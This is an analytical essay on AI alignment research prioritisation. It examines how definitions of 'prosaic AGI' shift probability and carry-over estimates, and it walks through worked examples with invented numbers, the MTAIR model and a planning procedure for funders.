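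Some impossibility results do reach that standard. For example, a statistician can guarantee a model's accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training examples, but not on examples that are recognizably different. Two models can give the same answers on all the training data and different answers everywhere else, and the data can't be used to tell which one is right. Christiano's approach was to alternate between proposing solutions to alignment and looking for obstructions as clear as this one. He expected that even if aligning prosaic AGI is infeasible, researchers would understand much better why after working on it.

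Christiano also saw pessimism about aligning prosaic AGI as a reason to study it, because infeasibility, if true, would be extremely important to know. It would mean that people couldn't quickly catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI, so they would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. He thought strong evidence of infeasibility would change researchers' priorities, and that without it AI developers probably wouldn't seriously consider a different approach or the necessary coordination.

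Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, doubted that such evidence would appear. He wrote that some possible AI designs are almost certainly both efficient and aligned, so researchers are unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody can build one. Aligned systems may take far more time and money to build than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons, and a proof that certain approaches fail would cover only a tiny part of the possibilities. If he's right, a planner who waits for a proof before changing course could wait forever, and Soares called for stopping without such a proof.

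It is hard to say which side has the stronger argument. Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019 that many of his disagreements with MIRI were messy and that nobody had made them precise. One person who answered the LessWrong question about feasibility admitted to addressing mostly a "stereotyped caricature" of MIRI's view, because people there said so little about it in public. MIRI published a series of long conversations in late 2021, ending with one between Shah and Yudkowsky, but the dispute continued. Christiano's point about confidence also applies to optimists, since nobody has shown that current methods will be enough.

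### Recent defenses of the theory

Agent foundations remains an active field, with a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and another announced for 2026, according to *Agent Foundations*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. Researchers in the field disagree about what their work has to do with language models.

The most general defense of agent foundations research is that agents are a phenomenon in the world, whatever they are made of. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the field as the study of that phenomenon by methods that are almost entirely mathematical, or arguably philosophical. If the phenomenon doesn't depend on what the agents are made of, a theorem about agents should apply to a transformer in a scaffold as much as to a recurrent network, and the definition of prosaic AGI has little effect on the value of the theory.

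Critics reply that much of the older theory rests on assumptions that don't hold for language models. One common assumption is that an agent's decision-making can be separated from its model of the world. Another is that the decision-making part is short enough for a person to understand, and approaches an ideal decision theory as systems become more powerful. A language model mixes knowledge and decision-making in the same billions of weights. Some critics have asked for testable predictions about current or near-future systems, and take the shortage of them as a sign that the idealized models may be irrelevant.

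Some theorists think that demand is misguided. People working on natural abstractions, a theory of which concepts very different minds would share, have said that anyone trying to apply it directly to language models is probably deeply confused. They want to finish the core theory of agency before connecting it to practice, possibly with AI speeding up the research. Others already see a connection. Solomonoff induction is an ideal, uncomputable method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and favors the short ones. Peter Bloem found that pretraining a model on a task resembling Solomonoff induction improved its text prediction. This is some evidence that the ideal method describes part of what language models do, but we can't infer much about their goals from a result about prediction.

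Another argument is that the theory will become more accurate as models get more capable and closer to ideal agents. Intuitions about today's models might then stop working, as physicists' everyday intuitions did when they studied very small things and had to rely on mathematics instead. If so, the failure of the older assumptions in 2026 wouldn't show that they will fail for AGI. A planner would find it difficult to check in advance whether this will happen.

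Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, criticizes a favorite slogan of the field in *"We are confused about agency"* (2026). He says people use the title phrase partly to signal membership in the group, and usually to support delaying AI until researchers have done certain mathematics. He is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong description. He compares agency to biological life, which has a few general principles, such as evolution, and many different mechanisms. In his view, statistics, economics and learning theory have already explained quite a lot about agency, so there may be no single elegant theory to find.

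Wyeth would rather have researchers pick the confusions that matter for safety, such as how to build a powerful learner whose knowledge people can read, and what it means for a system to reliably let people correct it. Both problems apply to the bug-fixing agent as well as to a design nobody has invented. He also suspects that people could build a self-improving agent with very little theory, citing the current direction of machine learning as an example. Better theory wouldn't automatically make such agents safe, because even agents designed from theory tend to become opaque as they run.

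Theorists disagree widely in the replies to Wyeth. One commenter thinks the flaws in the standard theory, in which an agent maximizes expected utility, are clues to a much better one, as anomalies in physics were before Einstein. Wyeth answers that there may be no unified theory of limited agents, as there is of space and time, and that AI safety is fundamentally an engineering problem, like landing on the moon. Another commenter accepts the moon comparison but thinks the field is at about the stage of the rocket equation, with most of the science still to do. A funder of "agent foundations" could be supporting any of these projects, which have quite different chances of helping with a prosaic AGI.

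### Byrnes and brain-like AGI

Byrnes (2025) expects AGI to need a new idea. In *My AGI safety research*, he writes that human intelligence depends on one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex. He thinks this algorithm differs from language models and is more powerful, and that nobody knows how it works. He expects the new idea to come when someone eventually reverse-engineers the algorithm or invents something similar. An AGI built that way would fall outside even the wide definition.

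He classes brain-like AGI as a yet-to-be-invented variation on model-based reinforcement learning with an actor and a critic. In such a system, one part predicts what will happen, the critic estimates how good that would be, and the actor chooses what to do. He says that aligning this design has more in common with aligning the programs that learned Atari and Go in the 2010s than with aligning today's language models. The design could even be called prosaic if known methods are described very generally, since reinforcement learning with an actor and a critic is decades old.

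His research mostly concerns the reward function, the code that scores a learner's performance. He imagines future engineers who have to write this function and find that the obvious choices become dangerous as the system approaches human ability. He wants them to have a useful literature to consult.

So far he has two kinds of plan, and he thinks both have severe problems:

- Developers could give the AGI particular desires, such as wanting to follow the law. Byrnes doubts that these desires would stay the same as the AGI kept learning and forming new concepts.
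- Developers could build something like human social instincts into the reward function. Some people do turn out kind, so the approach seems possible in principle. But the instincts may work only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of roughly equal power.

For 2026 he planned to work toward pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, or toward a proof that no solution exists.

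None of this is agent foundations as defined here, because it is meant for one design. Byrnes gets much of his evidence from neuroscience, and some of his work may not apply if the missing idea turns out to be LeCun's JEPA or a mathematical theory of reasoning. The boundary is somewhat blurry, since LessWrong's index files one of his posts under agent foundations. A lower probability of prosaic AGI would favor both his research and Kosoy's, but "not prosaic" covers many possible machines rather than one research program, so money for one doesn't fund the other.

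Seth Herd studies a design in between. In *My research agenda and work*, he tries to predict how developers will add continuous learning and executive function to language models, and what new alignment problems will result. He considers this the most likely route to an AI that could take control, but says that something like Byrnes's scenario could happen first. Herd's design might be prosaic under the wide definition but not under the middle one, though his reasons for studying it would be the same under both.

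### What Byrnes expects language models to lack

Byrnes thinks language models lack "real" continual learning, which he takes to involve more than keeping track of new facts. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, started from random weights and became an expert by playing against itself, and people invented mathematics and science with nobody to copy. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he argues that notes and longer prompts can't replace this kind of learning, just as no filing system would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a world expert.

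Byrnes starts from the fact that pretraining teaches by imitation. Suppose a program learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error over a million steps, adjusting its weights as it goes. A transformer is trained to predict each move the program makes throughout this process. Its developers then freeze its weights and have it continue. The transformer may copy the program's play at a given stage quite well. But to copy the program's learning, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes in another network, using only the temporary numbers it computes from its prompt. Byrnes accepts that a frozen model can imitate a few such changes, but he doesn't believe it can imitate millions. He says the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up is to run it.

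Solomonoff induction could do it because it considers all possible programs, including the exact learning algorithm. A transformer can only approximate that algorithm with the closest of its possible parameter settings.

The argument is fairly convincing about a frozen model that learned by imitation, but it covers less than it may seem. Byrnes himself warns readers not to conclude that language models can't lead to superintelligence. When a commenter suggested learning something in the prompt and then training it into the weights, Byrnes replied that the learning would come from the training code, and that whether such a system can work was outside the post's scope. The bug-fixing agent that trains overnight is a simple system of that kind. Another commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a February 2026 method from Sakana in which one network quickly generates small weight updates for another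 from a document. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as real continual learning. A third commenter thought his standard was arbitrary, since an agent with a database could keep acquiring usable knowledge indefinitely.

Byrnes has also softened his forecast. In December 2025 he guessed that the language-model approach would plateau before AGI. A few months later he told Liron Shapira, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that "plateau" had never been the right word, because chess engines keep getting better at chess without becoming generally intelligent. He now says language models will always fall short of the human brain in some ways. He admitted he would probably have been surprised by how capable they had become, though he had never made a firm prediction.

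Byrnes expects language models to struggle with novelty, and to struggle more the further a task is from anything in books, on the internet or in data that companies commissioned. Since he made this claim, GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games with the more helpful of its two harnesses. This counts against a simple version of the claim. But the test Byrnes proposes, which nobody can run, is whether a sealed data center of such models could spend a hundred years founding new sciences, and the games don't measure that.

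### What changes when the line moves

If the planner who gave prosaic AGI 60% under the middle definition and 85% under the wide one switches to the wide definition, the probability left for non-prosaic AGI falls from 40% to 15%. But reclassifying a recurrent network as prosaic doesn't make any theorem less useful for it.

A higher probability that AGI won't be prosaic is a reason to prioritize theory only if theory is more valuable in that case than it is for prosaic AGI. A planner who agrees with Kosoy has a reason to think it is. A planner who agrees with Soares thinks theory is necessary in either case, and has to ask whether it can be developed in time. A planner who agrees with Byrnes might fund work on non-prosaic AGI, but choose research on reward functions over theory.

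Dewey's 2017 estimate for MIRI's theory shows how easily this can go unnoticed. The estimate relied heavily on advanced AI being unlike the AI of the time. If advanced AI turns out to be a brain-like learner, Dewey will have been right that it is different, but its developers may still have more use for a good reward function than for a complete theory of reasoning.

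## Combining probability and relevance in a priority estimate

A planner can list several possible AGI designs instead of lumping all unfamiliar kinds of AI together as Dewey did. For each design, the planner can then estimate the probability that the first AGI will have it and how much a given kind of research would carry over to it.

In this example, one planner has assigned both numbers to four designs. All of the numbers are invented.

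| Design of the first AGI | Probability | Carry-over of current safety work | Probability × carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 5% | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Transformer with the standard additions | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| The same with continual learning added | 25% | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| A different design | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to 0.57, which is the expected relevance of current safety work. On average, the planner expects 57% of a result's value to remain when AGI arrives. In general, for designs with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and carry-overs *c*₁ to *c*ₙ:

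expected relevance = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ

The word "prosaic" doesn't appear in the formula, so to bring it in, the planner has to sort the designs into prosaic and non-prosaic ones. Suppose continual learning takes good engineering but no new idea about intelligence, while the "different design" does need one. The narrow definition then covers only the plain transformer, the middle definition also covers the standard additions, and the wide definition covers everything except the different design.

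Sorting the designs splits the sum into two parts:

expected relevance = *P*(prosaic) × average carry-over if prosaic + *P*(not prosaic) × average carry-over if not prosaic

Changing the definition of prosaic AGI can move the product of a design's probability and relevance between the prosaic and non-prosaic parts of the estimate, but the total stays the same as long as the planner's beliefs don't change.

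| Definition | Probability of prosaic AGI | Average carry-over if prosaic | Average carry-over if not | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Middle | 55% | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Wide | 80% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

Both averages fall as the definition widens, an effect statisticians call the Will Rogers phenomenon. Continual learning's carry-over of 0.4 is below the average for the designs already counted as prosaic, so adding it to that group lowers the group's average. Its carry-over is also above the 0.1 for the different design that remains in the other group, so that average falls too. The total stays at 0.57 because the prosaic group, which has the higher average, now has more of the probability.

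The reported probability of prosaic AGI can therefore change because the planner has changed the definition or because the planner has changed their view of AGI. Suppose the planner reported 55% last year and reports 80% now. If the planner has only switched from the middle definition to the wide one, the expected relevance of current safety work is still 0.57 and the budget should stay the same. If the planner has kept the middle definition but now believes that AGI won't need continual learning, 25 percentage points move to the standard additions and the expected relevance rises to 0.67.

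### How a definition can reverse a ranking

Planners who simply multiply the probability of prosaic AGI by the usefulness of the work tend to use one fixed value for usefulness. They also tend to leave out the case in which AGI isn't prosaic, which amounts to assuming the work would be worthless then.

If carry-over is fixed at 0.8 for prosaic AGI and zero for everything else, the estimate for current safety work is 0.04 (5% × 0.8) under the narrow definition, 0.44 under the middle one and 0.64 under the wide one. The estimate is sixteen times higher under the wide definition than under the narrow one, even though the planner's beliefs about the four designs are the same.

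Now suppose the same planner thinks of agent foundations as insurance against non-prosaic AGI, and gives it a carry-over of 0.5 if AGI isn't prosaic and zero if it is.

| Definition | Current safety work | Agent foundations | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.04 | 0.475 | Agent foundations |
| Middle | 0.44 | 0.225 | Current safety work |
| Wide | 0.64 | 0.10 | Current safety work |

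Theory looks about twelve times as relevant as current safety work under the narrow definition, but less than a sixth as relevant under the wide one. Changing the definition could therefore reverse a funder's research priorities.

The shortcut contains two mistakes, and fixing only one isn't enough. If the planner uses the correct average for each definition (1.00, 0.82 or 0.69) but still leaves out non-prosaic AGI, the estimates for current safety work are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.55. The wide estimate is almost right, because little of that work carries over to the only design it leaves out. The narrow estimate is far too low, because it leaves out 95% of the probability, including the agents that most current safety research is about.

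To compare the two kinds of research properly, the planner has to give theory a carry-over for each design as well. Say these are 0.3 for the plain transformer, 0.3 with the standard additions, 0.4 with continual learning and 0.5 for the different design. The expected relevance of theory is then

0.05 × 0.3 + 0.50 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.365

under all three definitions. Current safety work comes out ahead at 0.57, by a factor of about 1.6.

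A change of belief can still reverse this ranking. Each percentage point of probability that the planner moves from the standard additions to the different design lowers the estimate for current safety work by 0.007 and raises the estimate for theory by 0.002. Theory draws level after about 23 points, when the standard additions are at 27% and the different design is at 43%. The planner could also change the carry-overs. Someone who shares Soares's view that networks nobody understands are too dangerous to build might give theory 0.7 instead of 0.3 for a transformer with the standard additions. With the forecast unchanged, that would raise the estimate for theory to 0.565, almost level with current safety work.

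### The probability that prosaic AGI can be aligned

Leech's list of inputs includes the probability that anyone can align a prosaic AGI. This probability also changes with the definition, because it is an average over the designs it covers.

Suppose the planner gives a 90% probability that people could align the plain transformer, 70% for the version with standard additions, 40% for the one with continual learning, and 30% for the different design. The probability that prosaic AGI can be aligned is then 90% under the narrow definition, 72% under the middle one and 62% under the wide one. The probability that AGI can be aligned, prosaic or not, is about 56% under all three definitions.

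Two people who give 90% and 62% could therefore agree completely about how hard alignment is. But mixing estimates based on different definitions can give the wrong answer. If a planner multiplies the 55% probability of prosaic AGI from someone using the middle definition by the 90% from someone using the narrow one, the result is about a 50% chance that AGI will be prosaic and alignable. On the beliefs above, the chance is about 40%.

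A planner who wants to include alignability in the estimate should multiply the numbers for each design before adding up the results. Multiplying the group's averages is accurate only if carry-over and alignability are uncorrelated within the group, but in this example both are lower when continual learning is present. Under the wide definition, the product of the averages (0.80 × 0.69 × 0.62) is about 0.34, while adding up the results for the prosaic designs gives 0.365. The error is small here but would be larger if the designs differed more.

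Alignability is also an imperfect weight for research. A project's value depends on how much it improves the chance of success, so there is little reason to fund research on aligning an AGI that people would align anyway. In 2016, Christiano thought the main way understanding alignment could turn out not to be valuable was if alignment were very easy, but in that case researchers should be able to solve it quickly, or at least have a candidate solution, and then move on. Planners who expect a design to be easy to align should therefore give less weight to long research programs aimed at it.

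### When the line does matter

The invariance result holds only if the beliefs stay fixed. The definition can influence the beliefs people report, because reported probabilities depend partly on how the possibilities are grouped (partition dependence). A planner who first asks colleagues to split 100% between "prosaic" and "not prosaic", and only later asks about designs, may get answers that fit the earlier split. The formula can't correct this bias because it is already in the inputs.

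The definition of prosaic AGI also matters when a funding rule refers to it. Suppose a foundation divides $10 million between current safety work and theory in proportion to the probability that AGI will be prosaic. With the planner's numbers, current safety work gets $0.5 million under the narrow definition, $5.5 million under the middle one and $8 million under the wide one. The definition can also affect eligibility. Herd's work on language models that keep learning might qualify for a "prosaic alignment" fund under the wide definition but not under the middle one. The foundation can avoid this problem by naming the designs it wants people to study.

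The definition also changes how strongly prosaic AGI is correlated with early AGI. If AGI comes soon, people will have had little time to discover anything fundamentally new, so its builders will probably have used known methods. This mattered to Christiano because he guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later. He based the guess on simple heuristics about diminishing returns. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have worked on alignment beforehand, and each hour will have gone to more basic questions.

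To see what a tenfold weight does, take another planner, who uses the middle definition and gives early AGI a 30% chance. This planner thinks AGI will be prosaic with probability 0.9 if it comes early and 0.3 if it comes late. The ordinary probability of prosaic AGI is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48

With ten times the weight on early AGI, it becomes

(10 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (10 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 2.91 / 3.7 ≈ 0.79

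So although the planner gives prosaic AGI a 48% probability, futures where AGI is prosaic account for about 79% of the importance of an hour's work. Anyone who publishes the larger figure needs to label it as a share of importance, because a reader who takes it for a probability might apply the tenfold weight again.

The size of the adjustment depends on the definition. Under the wide definition, the same planner might give prosaic AGI a probability of 0.95 if AGI comes early and 0.7 if it comes late. The ordinary probability is then about 78% and the weighted one about 90%, an increase of 13 points instead of 31. The increase is smaller because the wide definition also includes most late designs, so AGI coming early is weaker evidence that it is prosaic. The planner can remove the dependence on the definition by giving every design an early and a late probability, and applying the weight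 before adding the probabilities up.

The factor of ten needs rechecking before reuse. Christiano wrote in November 2016, so ten of his 15 years have passed, and far more people work on alignment now. His factor also leaves out how long the research takes. Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of being ready if AGI comes early and an 80% chance if it comes late. With the tenfold weight, the early case contributes 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the late case 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Most of the theory's value still comes from late AGI, even though each hour of useful work would count for much more in the early case.

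### What it would be worth to know the design

Christiano's 1/*p* limit on the value of knowing design details in advance is a special case of expected relevance, in which work on the most likely design has a carry-over of 1 to that design and 0 to the others. In the example with four designs, the most likely one has a probability of 50%, so the limit is 2. Current safety work has an expected relevance of 0.57, slightly above the 0.5 in the special case, because some of it applies to several designs. Research that was certain to apply in full would therefore be worth only 1/0.57, or about 1.75, times as much. On these numbers, waiting to find out what AGI looks like would be worthwhile only if the delay did very little harm.

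A reader told Christiano that the limit should use the *least* likely possibility. The reader imagined a research community that divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities and so puts 5% into the plain transformer. If AGI turned out to be a plain transformer, knowing this in advance would have multiplied the useful effort by 20. Christiano answered that he was thinking about the expected impact of the first unit of effort, which goes to the most likely possibility. The reader accepted this for one person but pointed out that a group would work on several approaches to reduce the risk.

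Both calculations are right, but spreading the effort has a price. If nothing carries over between designs, a community that divides its work in proportion to the probabilities can expect this share to be useful:

0.05² + 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.355

Putting all the work into the most likely design gives 0.50. Spreading it across designs can still be sensible, because the tenth team on one design probably learns less than the first team on another, and because it reduces the risk of having done no work on the design that gets built.

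Unlike expected relevance, the 1/*p* limit has the weakness of depending on how finely the planner divides the designs. If the planner splits "transformer with the standard additions" into ten variants of 5% each, the most likely single entry becomes continual learning at 25%, and the limit doubles from 2 to 4. Expected relevance stays at 0.57 if the carry-over to each variant is still 0.8. A large 1/*p* is worrying only if the entries need different research.

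### The MTAIR model

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the most ambitious attempt to put designs and safety research in one calculation. The project maps the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI, extending Cottier and Shah's earlier diagram. The team also built a first software version of the map, in which users can enter probabilities and see what follows from them.

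MTAIR forecasts "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do, or quickly learn to. As Daniel_Eth (2021), in *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, explains, the model estimates its arrival in three ways. It looks at specific routes, at analogies with other technologies, and at trends in automation and in the subfields of AI. The model has seven routes:

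- current deep learning with business-as-usual advances
- evolutionary algorithms, including simulated evolution
- hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods
- designs based on cognitive science
- emulation or simulation of a whole brain
- neuromorphic AI, which borrows low-level processes from the brain without copying its overall structure
- anything else

Each route generally succeeds once both its hardware and software requirements are met, and the first route to succeed sets the date. The model derives a route's chances from more basic beliefs, so users don't have to start from a hunch about whether AGI will be "prosaic". For example, someone who believes deep learning will succeed soon after computers match the human brain would give heavy weight to an estimate of the computation a person's brain does between birth and adulthood. A skeptic might base the requirement on the far larger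 amount of computation that evolution used. A user convinced by Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" would lower the chances of the statistical-symbolic hybrid.

The team planned to use history to estimate the chance of unknown routes. It counted about six proposed methods in the 65 years since 1956, which suggests roughly a 9% chance per year that someone will propose another. The team acknowledged that this rate depends on how one counts methods. The rate also doesn't account for whether a new method would work.

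The list of routes is too coarse in one place for estimating carry-over. If continual learning counts as business as usual, the planner's first three designs would probably all fall under current deep learning with business-as-usual advances. Their carry-overs range from 1.0 to 0.4, but a single category would give them all the average of 0.69. The list is much more detailed than the planner's about what "a different design" could be, which would help someone choosing between agent foundations and research on brain-like AGI.

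Another limitation is that only the estimate based on specific routes predicts which kind of AGI comes first. The analogies and trends give dates but not designs, so they can't be combined with carry-over unless the user adds an assumption. Taking the earliest of several uncertain dates also biases the forecast toward early arrival, because the earliest date is likely to contain an unusually optimistic error. Requiring both hardware and software creates the opposite bias, and the team didn't know which bias was larger.

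MTAIR's treatment of safety research was less developed than the rest. In its model of iterated amplification, the research has to be ready before advanced AI is, and it has to produce systems that can compete with unaligned ones. The team recommended asking how much each research agenda depends on a particular kind of AI, which is close to asking for its carry-over. For example, interpretability tools for vision models might not transfer well to language models. But the model mostly gave each agenda its own path to success, which didn't suit interpretability, since several other agendas use it. The team also had trouble representing research that fails to reach its goal but produces useful results along the way, and such results make up a good deal of carry-over.

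The project's online series, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, calls the model preliminary, so the model's structure is more useful to a planner than any particular output would be.

### A procedure for planners

A planner can get most of the benefit with a spreadsheet.

1. **List the designs.** They must not overlap, and they must include "something else" so that the probabilities add up to 100%. It helps to separate designs by features that affect the research, such as whether the weights change in use or whether people can read the system's reasoning. Whether a feature counts as a new idea doesn't matter at this stage.
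2. **Date them.** "Standard additions" needs a date stamp, such as 1 October 2026, and so does any other phrase that refers to current practice. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) shows why. It takes "current methods" to mean known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", and then says that it hasn't defined the term precisely. Someone who reads the page in 2026 has to guess which later techniques the arguments were meant to cover.
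3. **Ask for both numbers for each design.** The probability question is "How likely is the first AGI to have this design?" The carry-over question is "If it does, what share of this result's value will remain?" The planner should ask about carry-over separately for each kind of research, because a behavioral test and a method of reading written reasoning can fare very differently on the same machine.
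4. **Multiply, add, and then try other lines.** The total should be the same wherever the line goes. If it changes, the planner has probably kept an old average or left out the non-prosaic designs.

People have to answer the carry-over question on the assumption that AGI has the stated design. *Definitions for Conditions* covers AI paradigms and safety techniques, but respondents rated them separately. Kilian and colleagues then built scenarios by pairing every condition with every other and averaging each pair's ratings.

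An average can't replace a conditional estimate. The survey gave the current paradigm 0.50 and the scaling of current safety techniques 0.42, which average to 0.46. If these scores were probabilities, the chance of both being true would be at most 0.42, and the chance that safety techniques scale if the current paradigm is enough could be anything from zero to 84%. Kilian and colleagues didn't need a probability for each pair because they were comparing scenarios, but a planner who wants to estimate carry-over does.

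Their framework also shows why the list of designs should be short. Its 47 conditions can be combined into more than 15 million scenarios. With four designs and two kinds of research, a planner needs only four probabilities and eight estimates of how much each kind of research would carry over to each design. A colleague could provide these in half an hour.

After the first round, it's worth checking which answers the result depends on. Raising current safety work's carry-over to the standard additions by 0.1 adds 0.05 to its total, while the same increase for the different design adds only 0.02. An experiment testing whether chat results hold for agents with tools would therefore improve this planner's estimate more than another argument about exotic architectures. To look for partition dependence, the planner can also give some colleagues a version of the list that splits one design into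 two, and see whether they assign the two parts a higher combined probability than other colleagues assign the single design.

### Cost, tractability and crowding

Expected relevance is only one part of a priority estimate. It gives the share of a result's value that will remain, but not how valuable the result was to begin with or what it cost. So the planner's figures of 0.57 and 0.365 don't mean that current safety work deserves 1.6 times as much money as theory.

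A fuller estimate multiplies expected relevance by the value of a result that applies in full, and by the number of such results that another million dollars would buy. That number depends on tractability (how readily effort produces results) and crowding (how many people have already taken the easier projects). A researcher who studies AGI modeled on the brain's neocortex commented on this to MTAIR. The researcher had views on whether that design or prosaic AGI was more likely, but doubted that the answer mattered much to the decision, because people should prepare for both.

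Crowding can easily outweigh a difference in relevance. Suppose ten times as many people work on current safety as on theory, and the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already there. If everything else is equal, theory now has the higher priority, at 0.365 to 0.057. But if a theorist also takes ten times as long to produce a result of the same value, theory falls to 0.0365, below current safety again. In this invented case, the forecasts about AGI's design change the comparison by a factor of 1.6, while crowding and tractability each change it by a factor of ten.
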